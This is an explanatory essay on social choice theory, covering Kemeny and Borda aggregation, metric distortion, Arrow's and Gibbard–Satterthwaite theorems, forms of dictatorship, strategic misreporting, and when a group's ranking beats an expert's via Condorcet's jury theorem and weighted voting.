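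Counting all pairs can make a method look better than it is, because the count includes pairs on which everybody already agrees. In the five-person example, the majority's ranking agrees with the minority's on one pair in three, B above C, but the minority loses both disputed pairs. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) counts only disputed pairs when it compares ways of combining the priorities of a larger and a smaller group. As the two groups' priorities approach direct opposition, averaging, Borda and a median all move towards the larger group's ranking, and the smaller group's share of disputed pairs falls towards zero. So Borda, despite its reputation for compromise, does not produce one when a group is split into two opposed camps.

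Proportionality has less appeal on an expert problem. If one repair will stop the roof leaking and another will not, giving the mistaken minority a share of the ranking does not help. Lederer and colleagues accept that following the majority, as Kemeny's rule does, is desirable when the aim is to discover a true ranking.

### The cost of computing a ranking

Plurality and Borda need only addition. The Schulze method takes longer, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of solutions, which is manageable for hundreds of them. Kemeny is much harder to compute because it looks for the best of all possible rankings, and the number of rankings grows very quickly. Three solutions have six possible rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two quintillion.

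Better search methods avoid checking every ranking, but the problem is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every profile as the list grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Earlier proofs covered groups of four, and Peters proved in July 2026 that the problem is already hard with three people. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction for the proof, which settled a question that had been open for 25 years. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that the problem is still hard when the three rankings are all equally far apart. With two people the problem is easy, because either person's ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

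These results concern the worst profiles and matter little to a committee with six solutions and 720 possible rankings. For longer lists, Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, first find the pairs that must appear in a particular order in every Kemeny ranking, then search only the rankings that keep those pairs in that order.

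Another option is an approximation such as Copeland's method, which ranks solutions by how many others they beat in pairwise comparisons. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) compares it with a method that, for complete rankings, produces the Borda order. The Borda order's total distance is guaranteed to be at most five times the minimum, but Copeland's rankings tended to be closer to the profile in the experiments.

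### What rankings conceal

All these methods use the order of people's preferences but not their strength, and researchers measure how much this can worsen the result by a quantity called distortion. In the most studied version, people and solutions are points in a space, a solution is worse for a person the farther away it is, and everyone ranks the nearest solution first. The software has the rankings but not the distances. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the total distance from everyone to the solution it picks and the total distance to the best solution.

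No method that always gives the same answer for the same rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose one person prefers solution A, another prefers solution B, and the software picks A. The first person may be almost indifferent, at a distance of about 1 from both solutions, while the second is exactly at B, at a distance of 2 from A. The total distance is then about 3 for A and 1 for B. If the software picks B instead, the same rankings allow the mirror image of this arrangement. Tossing a coin gives an average total distance of about 2 in this case.

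*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for methods that reach these limits. Copeland has a distortion of 5, the best of any fixed method that predates this research. In 2020 three other researchers found a method that achieves 3, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later achieved the same with a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Under Plurality Veto, each solution starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from the solution they like least among those with points left, and the last solution with a point wins. In the nine-person example, A's five opponents remove its four points and C's four opponents remove its three, so B wins whatever the order of turns.

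Methods that use chance can do better. Cai and colleagues reduced the distortion to 2.1248, very close to the proven minimum of 2.1126 for any method. Their method may spread its probabilities over many solutions, which makes the result hard to explain or audit. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove that a lottery between two solutions can always get below 3, though in general only by a tiny amount. They obtain a more useful bound of 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²) when a share r of the group has the same first choice.

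In the nine-person example, r is 4/9 and the bound is about 2.48. The lottery that achieves it gives A a 59 per cent chance and B a 41 per cent chance. A group would have to trust worst-case guarantees a great deal to accept those odds for a solution that most of its members rank last. A low distortion limits the damage from the least favourable set of hidden preferences, but it does not identify the best choice for the preferences people probably have.

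The results also depend heavily on the model. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, replace distances with benefits between 0 and 1. In the older version of that model, where people rank without error, plurality has the best guarantee of any fixed method, while Borda and Copeland have no guarantee at all. Alipour and Goyal assume instead that people sometimes misorder solutions, especially ones they value about equally. Borda and Copeland then have a distortion of at most

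β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where a higher β means fewer errors. If β is 2, a person who values one solution at 1 and another at 0 orders them correctly 88 per cent of the time, and the bound is about 2.6 however long the list is. Plurality does worse as solutions are added, up to a ceiling that depends on β. Plurality Veto, so good in the distance model, also deteriorates on long lists. Copeland does respectably in both models, which is a better argument for it than first place in either.

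Most of this research is about choosing a single winner. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha, 2026) extends it to full rankings by letting each person attach a weight to each place. One person might care only about the first place, and another about the first five. If the software has these weights, it can keep the distortion at 3. If it doesn't have them and they differ between people, the best possible guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of solutions, even when everyone has the same total weight to distribute. A group that plans to use the whole ranking should therefore ask its members how much the lower places matter to them.

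A more basic objection to distortion as a standard is that it adds up costs across people, and Arrow held that comparing one person's welfare with another's has no meaning. Asking people to divide their support among options, as Rodriguez's design does, runs into the same difficulty, because the divisions provide no common unit for comparing two people. Adding up such divisions is called cumulative voting. In the three-person example, person 1 may want s1 just as much as person 3 wants s3, but gives it only 0.5 because s2 is equally good.

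### The work of ranking a long list

Every method here except plurality requires more than each person's favourite, but a full ranking becomes unreasonable to ask for as the list grows. A list of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs, and even someone who sorts it efficiently may need 525 comparisons or more. Public platforms collect far longer lists. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026) reports that residents of Madrid submitted 27,309 proposals on the city's platform between 2015 and 2019.

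Lee and colleagues proposed an algorithm that approximates the Borda ranking without full rankings. It picks a person and two ideas at random, asks which idea the person prefers, and gives that idea a point. After many repetitions, it ranks the ideas by points. This works because an idea's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across the whole group, so a random sample of comparisons can estimate it.

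The researchers tested the algorithm on data from a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law. The public had proposed between 2 and 15 ideas on each of the 41 topics, and 308 participants ranked randomly chosen subsets of them, which yielded 72,003 comparisons. The researchers shuffled each topic's comparisons, fed them to the algorithm one by one, and noted how many it took for the error to fall to 5 per cent and to 10 per cent. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The number of comparisons needed rose linearly with the number of ideas, m. It was about 191m − 517 for an error of 5 per cent and 84m − 228 for an error of 10 per cent.

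Extending the first line to 100 ideas gives a total of 18,583 comparisons, or about 19 for each of 1,000 participants. Accepting the larger error would reduce that to about 8 each. Nobody ran a consultation of that size, and the longest list in the data had only 15 ideas. The researchers also measured error against a ranking computed from the same comparisons. With an error of 5 per cent, each idea's score can be off by up to a tenth of the average score, so ideas in the crowded middle of the list could easily change places.

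Sampling reduces each person's work only when many people share it. By the same formula, ten people with 20 ideas would need about 3,300 comparisons, or 330 each, but the list contains only 190 pairs, so they would do better to rank all 20. Sampling suits a group the size of a city, but most decision-room experiments used groups of ten or fewer, which did not need it.

The Finnish data also bear on whether to ask participants to rate, compare or rank ideas. When participants rated ideas with stars, the previous rating affected the next one. A one-star rating followed another one-star rating 41 per cent of the time, but a five-star rating only 22 per cent. Ranking a small group of ideas together took less time per comparison than judging pairs, and could cut the total time by up to two thirds.

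Later work has reduced how much information the software needs. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) studies software that asks each person for a favourite, then a next favourite, and skips the rest of the ranking where possible. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) adapts the veto method to use few rounds and short messages. One of the lotteries by Cai and colleagues uses only how often each solution is people's favourite among three, yet its distortion is at most 7/3, lower than any fixed method can guarantee from complete rankings.

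Choosing which ideas to show to whom remains difficult. A proposal that hardly anyone sees can lose under any of these methods, even if every ranking counts equally. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) treats this choice as a separate problem, in which the software uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. For example, the software might show rarely seen ideas to more people.

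## What makes a rule a dictatorship, and why is it hard to avoid?

The methods for combining equal votes all give poor results on some profiles. Borda's winner can depend on a solution that nobody wants to adopt, and pairwise majorities can form a cycle, but a dictatorship has neither fault. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more solutions, only a dictatorship can meet four plausible requirements on every profile. People also use the word "dictatorship" for several arrangements that the proof does not cover.

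### Four arrangements with one name

A dictator in Arrow's sense is one fixed person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else submits. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) describes a dictatorship more simply, as a rule that always returns the preference order of one specific agent. The two definitions differ only when the dictator is indifferent between solutions. In the three-person example, person 1 splits support equally between s1 and s2. Suppose person 1's ranking decides, and person 3, who prefers s2 to s1, settles any ties. The result is s2, s1, s3. Person 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though the collective ranking places s2 above s1 and person 1's own ranking ties them.

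If we look only at submitted rankings, a manager who consults the staff and then submits the only ranking that counts is also a dictator. The staff may have changed the manager's mind, but a theorem about submitted rankings does not account for that influence.

A representative-voter rule adopts the individual ranking that best fits the group's rankings as a whole. It always copies one person, but which person it copies can change when the group's rankings change. Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, call the wider class of rules that always copy somebody "generalised dictatorships". Random dictatorship picks one person by lot and adopts that person's ranking.

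| Arrangement | Whose ranking wins | How others can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's dictatorship | The same person's on every profile | Only where the dictator is indifferent |
| Consulting leader | The leader's | By persuading the leader |
| Representative-voter rule | The one that best fits the profile | By submitting a different ranking |
| Random dictatorship | That of a person drawn by lot | Only if the lot falls on them |

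Rodriguez's software can pick its dictator by centrality in the trust network. *Representative-Voter Rules* (Endriss, 2014) describes a function that takes the profile and returns the person whose ranking the group adopts. If it returns the same person for every profile, the rule is a dictatorship by Arrow's definition. Centrality depends on trust links, not votes. On any one problem, while the links stay the same, the software therefore picks the same person whatever rankings people submit, which makes that person a dictator in Arrow's sense too.

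Rodriguez places this rule at the extreme end of representative rules because one person represents everybody. The rule uses that person's ranking whether or not it resembles anyone else's.

### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Arrow's result with five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible profile, however much people disagree.
- Ordering: the collective ranking compares every two solutions, and it is transitive. If x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
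- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where anyone places other solutions.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

With two or more people and three or more solutions, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails only the ordering condition, because it can produce cycles. Borda fails independence. Plurality fails both independence and the Pareto principle, since two solutions that are nobody's favourite tie at zero even if everyone prefers one to the other. A dictatorship meets every condition except the last, which forbids a dictator.

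The proof shows that any rule that meets the other four conditions must have a dictator. A set of people is called decisive if, for every pair of solutions, the collective ranking puts one above the other whenever everyone in the set does. The Pareto principle makes the whole group decisive.

A set G that can decide one pair of options against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in G does and everyone else ranks y above x. Now suppose everyone in G ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The collective ranking puts x above y because of G, and y above z because everyone agrees on that, so by transitivity it puts x above z. This holds however the people outside G order x and z, so by independence G can always get x above z. Similar arguments cover the other pairs, which makes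 G decisive.

Now take any decisive set of at least two people, split it into two parts, P and Q, and suppose they rank as follows:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| P | x, y, z |
| Q | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

These are the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle. Everyone in P and Q ranks y above z, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts x above z, P is decisive, because only P ranks x above z and it has prevailed against everyone else. If it does not, z is at least as high as x, so y is above x. Only Q ranks y above x, so Q is decisive. Either way, a smaller set is decisive, and we can keep splitting it until it contains one person, the dictator.

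### Removing a solution can reverse the other two

Most rules in use give up independence, including direct democracy as Rodriguez's software computes it. In the three-person example, direct democracy gives s1, s2 and s3 totals of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so s3 ranks above s2. If s1 turns out to be illegal and the group deletes it, the software rescales each person's remaining links so their weights add to 1, and the 0.5 that person 1 gave to s1 passes to s2. The new totals are 1.1 for s2 and 0.9 for s3, so s2 now ranks above s3.

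| Solutions on the list | s1 | s2 | s3 | Order of s2 and s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | s3 above s2 |
| Without s1 | – | 1.1 | 0.9 | s2 above s3 |

Nobody has changed their mind about s2 and s3. Strictly, Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same list, but the same reversal happens if s1 stays on the list but person 1 turns against it and gives everything to s2.

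The software could leave person 1's freed half unused, which would keep s3 ahead by 0.9 to 0.6. Person 1 would then have half as much influence as person 3 over the remaining choice, merely because they had liked a solution that the group deleted. Rescaling seems better, but it lets someone who wants s3 to win propose a solution that appeals to the supporters of s2.

### What each way out costs

A group can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. Giving up universal domain does the least harm, if the group's preferences allow it. When an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions, and the median person's favourite beats every other solution. Preferences in the nine-person example are single-peaked when the solutions are ordered A, B, C. Four people have their peak at A, two at B and three at C, so the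 median person is the fifth, whose favourite is B, the Condorcet winner.

A group cannot guarantee that its members will have such preferences. Tax rates fall naturally along a line, but roof repairs that differ in price, noise and durability may not. Discussion might help people see a problem as a choice along one dimension. The Stanford encyclopedia cites an experiment with deliberative polls that recorded people's preferences before and after group discussion, and the results were consistent with this idea. Software that relies on such preferences still needs a rule for profiles that don't fit the pattern.

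Giving up ordering does not fully solve the problem. A rule could rank one solution above another only where everyone agrees, and leave other pairs undecided. In the nine-person example no pair has unanimous support, so this rule would leave every pair undecided. A rule could instead compare every pair but require only strict preferences to be transitive, so that ties need not carry over from one pair to the next. Gibbard proved in 1969 that if such a rule keeps Arrow's other conditions, it has a set of oligarchs. They get their way when they all agree, and each of them can stop the collective ranking from putting one solution strictly above another, much like the veto each brother had in the sawmill decision.

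Without the Pareto principle, the available rules are worse. One returns the same ranking whatever people submit, and another always reverses one person's preferences.

Ratings avoid the theorem because they contain more information than a ranking. If people score each solution separately from 0 to 10 and the software adds up the scores, deleting one solution does not change the totals of the others, provided people would have given the same scores if the list had been different. In the Finnish consultation on off-road traffic, a person's previous star rating affected the next one, which suggests that this condition may not hold. Adding scores also requires a 7 to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Rodriguez's divisions of support also contain more information than a ranking, but they fail on independence because each person has a fixed amount to divide.

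The remaining option is to give up independence, as Borda, Kemeny and most other familiar methods do. These methods produce a complete group ranking from any set of individual rankings and treat all members equally. But adding or removing a solution can change the order of the others, and members may be able to influence the result by ranking insincerely.

### Why the theorem does not favour dictatorship

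Arrow proved that the five conditions conflict, but his proof does not establish which one a group should drop. A dictatorship satisfies independence by ignoring everyone except one person on every profile. Kemeny's rule can violate independence, but in examples without cycles, including the nine-person one, it follows the pairwise majorities. For most value problems, occasionally violating independence is a much smaller loss than permanently excluding everyone but the dictator.

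The political scientist William Riker and the economist Amartya Sen drew different lessons from the theorem, neither of which is an argument for dictatorship. Riker took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information for good social choices, which is a reason to ask people for more information.

Appointing a dictator may not remove the problem. Arrow's theorem also applies to a single person who combines several criteria, if each criterion only puts the solutions in order. If the first brother had owned the furniture company alone, he would still have had to combine sixteen criteria. Either one criterion would dictate his ranking, or his method would violate one of the theorem's other conditions.

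### When people can gain by misreporting

Giving up independence makes it possible for someone to gain from a false ranking. The Stanford encyclopedia illustrates this for the Borda count with fifteen people and four solutions:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z, W |
| 6 | X, Z, W, Y |
| 8 | Z, X, Y, W |

Z wins with 37 points to 36 for X. If the person in the top row submits X, Y, W, Z instead, X wins by 37 to 36. This person prefers X to Z, so they benefit from misreporting their ranking.

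Suppose a rule accepts every profile, always picks exactly one winner, and allows at least three solutions to win. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such a rule either has a dictator or, on some profile, lets somebody get a winner they like better by misreporting their ranking. A dictatorship is immune to this because the dictator already gets what they ask for and nobody else's ranking has any effect.

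The theorem concerns single winners, but *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that systems that return a whole ranking largely face the same problem. Lederer assumes that people want the collective ranking to be as close as possible to their own in Kendall distance. If there are five or more solutions and an even number of people, or four solutions and a number of people divisible by four, no rule can treat everyone equally, respect unanimous preferences between any two solutions, and never reward a misreport. A computer search found the proof, and a separate proof checker verified it. The shortest version Lederer found uses roughly 200 profiles.

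For some groups with an odd number of members, the question is still open. With three solutions, nobody can gain from a misreport in this sense under Kemeny's rule, given a suitable way of breaking ties. This guarantee depends on people caring equally about every pair. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) repeats an example about a professor who ranks three job candidates A, B, C. The rankings B, A, C and A, C, B each differ from this on one pair. If all three candidates would accept the job, the professor will much prefer A, C, B, because it puts A first. When a group uses only the top of its ranking, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to Kemeny's rule.

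Lederer also compares how much a person can gain by lying about their ranking. The comparison counts the pairs of solutions that the collective ranking orders the same way as the person's true ranking, and finds the largest factor by which lying can multiply that count. For Borda the factor has no limit, because lying can raise the count from zero. With six solutions, it is between 9 and 15 for Kemeny and 4 for the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders solutions by the worst place anyone gives them. But under Minimal Compromise one person can push a solution to the bottom, or into a tie there, by ranking it last. In the nine-person example, this rule puts B first and ties A with C.

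A rule can also keep most of a dictatorship's resistance to lying without having a full dictator. Athanasoglou and colleagues describe semi-dictator rules, under which one person's ranking stands except at certain fixed places. If the semi-dictator ranks A, B, C, D, E, the other person might decide the order of the top two. With two people, these are the only rules that respect unanimous preferences, treat all solutions alike and ensure that no one gains by misreporting, with gains again measured by Kendall distance. Full dictatorship is the special case with no such places. A firm could use such a rule to let its engineer choose the two safest designs and its finance director choose between them.

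These theorems show only that someone can gain by lying on some profile. To do so, a person needs to know much about the other rankings and work out which lie will help. For some rules that calculation is NP-hard, but this too is a worst-case result, and the calculation may be easy in a committee of nine. A decision support system can make lying harder by keeping rankings secret until everyone has submitted one. Meeting-room systems that display a tally, let people talk and then repeat the vote make lying easier, because everyone knows the earlier rankings when they vote again.

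Some misreports are also fairly harmless. In the nine-person example, A wins under plurality. B's two supporters both prefer C to A, and if they vote for C, C wins by five to four. Dowding and van Hees regard this as sincere manipulation, because a person openly supports a compromise they prefer to the likely winner. By contrast, someone who ranks a good solution last to stop it from winning gives the group false information.

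Averaging richer inputs does not solve the problem. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models a majority and a minority that disagree about whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. Each group reports how much weight it gives to features of the outcomes, and the software averages the weights. The majority can exaggerate enough to move the average in any direction it likes, whatever the minority reports. When neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case.

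Under the dictator in Rodriguez's design, members gain nothing by voting falsely, but they can still gain by misreporting whom they trust. If the dictator is chosen by in-degree, the number of trust links a member receives, each link works like a vote for a candidate. With three or more possible dictators, members may have reason to link to a tolerable candidate who can win instead of the one they trust most.

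### Drawing the dictator by lot

Using chance to choose a solution only partly avoids dictatorship. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more solutions, a rule must be a random dictatorship if nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking and a solution has no chance of winning when everyone prefers the same other solution to it. In a random dictatorship, each person has a fixed probability of being the one whose favourite wins. If the rule treats everyone equally, that probability is 1/n for each of n people.

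People have no reason to misreport their rankings under this rule, because a person's ranking matters only if they are drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. Minorities also get their share over time. In the self-driving car model, a minority of 30 per cent would win 30 per cent of the disputed cases on average. But as Feffer and colleagues note, Gibbard called this kind of rule "unattractive", and the nine-person example suggests why. A wins with a probability of 4/9, although five people rank it last. B, which beats both other solutions head-to-head, wins with a probability of only 2/9. The results may even out for a club that chooses a restaurant every month, but a firm that builds one sawmill draws only once.

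### How well can one person's ranking represent a group?

Copying one person's ranking can give a good result. In the nine-person example, the smallest bloc's ranking, B, C, A, represents the group best. It is the Kemeny ranking, with a total distance of 11, compared with 13 for A, B, C and 14 for C, B, A. Copying a person drawn at random gives an average total distance of (4 × 13 + 3 × 14 + 2 × 11) / 9, or about 12.9.

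With three solutions and an odd number of people, at least one person has always submitted a Kemeny ranking. Suppose that ranking is x, y, z. More than half the group ranks x above y, and more than half ranks y above z, so at least one person belongs to both majorities and has submitted x, y, z. This holds even when the majorities form a cycle, because Kemeny's rule then overrides only the weakest majority, the one for z over x.

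This can fail with four solutions. In Lederer's example, five people submit the rankings A, B, C, D; C, D, A, B; D, B, A, C; B, C, D, A; and A, D, C, B. The Kemeny ranking is D, A, B, C, with a total of 13. Nobody submitted it, and the best submitted ranking has a total of 14.

There is a limit to how far the best submitted ranking can fall short. Let K be a Kemeny ranking, and let D be the total distance from K to the rankings of all n people. Kendall distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through K cannot be shorter than the direct route. For any two people i and j,

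d(i, j) ≤ d(i, K) + d(K, j)

Add this up over every ordered pair of different people. The left side becomes the sum of all n people's totals. On the right, each person's distance to K appears 2(n − 1) times, which gives 2(n − 1) × D. Dividing by n shows that

average total of a submitted ranking ≤ (2(n − 1)/n) × D

The ranking of a person drawn at random has, on average, a total less than twice the minimum, unless everyone agrees and both are zero. The best submitted ranking is at least as good as the average, so the same bound applies to it. In the nine-person example, the bound is about 19.6, well above the actual average of 12.9.

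Endriss and Grandi show that no rule that copies one person can guarantee a factor below 2 for groups of every size. They use yes-or-no questions, but the example carries over to rankings. Suppose five people rank ten solutions and agree except that each swaps a different neighbouring pair. One swaps the first and second solutions, another the third and fourth, and so on. The ranking with no swaps differs from each person's ranking on one pair, for a total of 5 disagreements. Copying one person gives the group a swap that nobody else made, so the result differs from each of the other four rankings on two pairs, for a total of 8. With 100 people and 200 solutions, the totals are 100 and 198.

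The software can easily find the best submitted ranking because it only has to compare the rankings it already has. But *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* cites a proof that even checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard in general. A group with a long list may therefore prefer to copy its most representative member's ranking, and can then point to a person who holds the resulting view.

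"Most representative" can mean different things. Endriss and Grandi compare the average-voter rule, which picks the submission with the smallest total distance to everyone's, with the majority-voter rule, which picks the one nearest to the majority's answers. In one example, 23 people answer five yes-or-no questions, and most people answer no to each. Ten say yes only to questions 2 and 3, ten say yes only to 4 and 5, two say yes only to 1, and one says yes to everything except 1. The majority-voter rule picks one of the two who said yes only to question 1, whose answers have 65 disagreements with the group's. The average-voter rule picks someone from either group of ten, whose answers have 48 disagreements. The majority-voter rule is slightly faster to compute, but the difference hardly matters for groups of this size.

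Neither rule is an Arrow dictatorship, because each could copy anyone's ranking. Unlike a dictatorship, both can reward people for misreporting their rankings. Athanasoglou and colleagues proved that, for many combinations of people and solutions, no rule can always return a submitted ranking while also treating everyone equally and never rewarding a misreport.

The bound of twice the minimum also depends on choosing the person by their ranking, or at least at random. If eight people submit A, B, C and the ninth submits C, B, A, copying any of the eight gives a total distance of 3, and copying the ninth gives 24. Choosing by centrality could select the ninth person as easily as anyone else. On an expert problem, the group might want the ninth person's ranking if that person knows more than the others, but it can't tell from the distances between rankings who knows more.

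## When is a group's ranking more accurate than an expert's?

In an expert problem, a group wants the ranking closest to the truth. One expert's ranking may be more accurate than the members' combined ranking, depending on how often each person is right and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. A group chooses between two solutions, one of which is correct. Each person picks the correct one with the same probability p, and people are independent, meaning that one person's success makes nobody else's more or less likely. If an odd number n of people vote, the majority is right with probability

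P(n) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h)

Here h is the number of people who are right. It runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h people from n. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if p is above one half (and below 1), this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0. For people who are right 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

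| Number of people | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 9 | 73.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% |
| 17 | 80.1% |
| 101 | 98% |

So it takes 17 such people to match an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. If each person is right only 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 70.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting is the most reliable rule under these assumptions if both solutions are equally likely to be correct beforehand.

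### When people make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who never talk to each other may still rely on the same evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). For example, rainwater can run along a beam and stain the ceiling far from the hole in the roof. Tenants who judge by the stain will all suspect the wrong spot, so asking more of them will not help.

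Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies a simple model of shared errors. Each person copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the leader is right as often as everybody else, the correlation between any two people's votes is π². When the leader is right, each person is right with probability p + π(1 − p). When the leader is wrong, this drops to p(1 − π). With p at 0.6, these formulas give:

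| Chance of copying the leader | Correlation | 17 people | Unlimited number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 78.3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 73.8% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 68.4% | 60% |

The accuracy of a very large group drops suddenly when π passes one sixth. Beyond that point, a wrong leader pulls each person's chance of being right below one half, so a very large group repeats every mistake the leader makes. At π = 0.3, the group is most accurate with 15 people, and adding more makes it less accurate. If the leader were the expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, a very large group would be no more accurate than the expert alone.

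This much dependence would be hard to notice in practice. Two independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree on 52 per cent of questions. With a correlation of 0.04 they agree on 54 per cent, yet the upper limit on a large group's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 60 per cent. Real dependence need not follow this model, and other patterns with the same correlation can reduce accuracy less. Even so, a group cannot work out its own accuracy from its members' individual accuracy alone.

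The encyclopedia describes a more modest version of the theorem, in which the evidence is misleading on some problems but helpful more often than not. Larger groups are still more reliable, but as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty.

Discussion before the vote is another source of dependence. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, model uninformed voters who keep meeting other people and either adopt or oppose their views. A few leaders never change their minds. If individual voters end up right more often than not, the majority is right more often still. But the majority can be less accurate than if the voters had listened only to the leaders and never to each other. In simulations, accuracy was lower in networks dominated by a few highly connected people, and higher where people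 mostly dealt with their neighbours, because their votes were less correlated. The model leaves out the main potential benefit of a real discussion, because its voters copy opinions without exchanging reasons.

### How much should an expert's vote count?

Besides voting equally or deferring to the expert, a group can count everyone's ranking but give the expert's more weight. It can use probability theory to calculate the right weight.

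Suppose an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time votes for X, and three colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time vote for Y. The probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.4³, or 0.0512, if X is correct, and 0.2 × 0.6³, or 0.0432, if Y is correct. If both solutions were equally likely beforehand, X is now more likely to be correct. When a fourth such colleague also votes for Y, the two probabilities become 0.0205 and 0.0259, and Y is more likely to be correct.

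In general, each person's vote multiplies the odds of their solution by p/(1 − p). The expert's vote multiplies them by 4 and a colleague's by 1.5. Three colleagues together multiply the odds by 3.375 and four by about 5.06. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted majority in which each person's weight is

w = log(p / (1 − p))

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) presents this result for people who judge independently and two equally likely answers. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits it to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. The expert's weight is 3.42 times a colleague's. A person who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other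 answer.

On an expert problem where everyone is right more than half the time, the expert should act as dictator exactly when the expert's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed the product of everyone else's odds. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time should therefore decide alone in a group with up to three colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, but not with four.

Small changes in competence can switch the best rule from letting one person decide to taking a simple majority vote. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three people are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, and the third should decide alone. If the first person improves to 65 per cent, a simple majority becomes best, though accuracy rises only from 70 per cent to about 72.

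The same is true when the expert gains a fourth colleague:

| Group | Equal votes | Expert alone | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and 2 colleagues | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Expert and 4 colleagues | 75.2% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Expert and 16 colleagues | 82.9% | 80.0% | 85.9% |

With four colleagues, the best rule overrides the expert only when all four disagree with the expert, which happens less than 5 per cent of the time. Although four colleagues can outweigh the expert on one question, it takes 17 to be as reliable as the expert over many questions. Giving everyone an equal vote becomes more accurate than following the expert once the group has 13 people, the expert and 12 colleagues.

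The weights are also based on the assumption that people judge independently. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose judgements are related into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating the bloc as one voter with its own accuracy. Ten tenants who had all read the same builder's report would then have far less weight than ten who had inspected the roof separately.

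### From two solutions to a whole ranking

To extend this reasoning to rankings, we need a model of how people get them wrong. In the Mallows model, a person compares every two solutions, orders each pair correctly with probability p, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. Rankings further from the truth are then less likely. As *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) states the model, a person submits a particular ranking with probability

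(1/Z) × e^(−β × d)

where d is the Kendall distance between that ranking and the true one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β equals log(p/(1 − p)), the same weight as before. With three solutions, a person with p at 0.6 submits the true ranking 28 per cent of the time, and a person with p at 0.8 does so 61 per cent of the time.

If people judge independently, we multiply the probabilities of their rankings, which adds up the distances in the exponent. The true ranking that makes the submitted ones most probable is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to them, which is the Kemeny ranking. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) credits the proof to Young. Kemeny's rule, which finds a compromise between rankings on a value problem, here gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of a fact.

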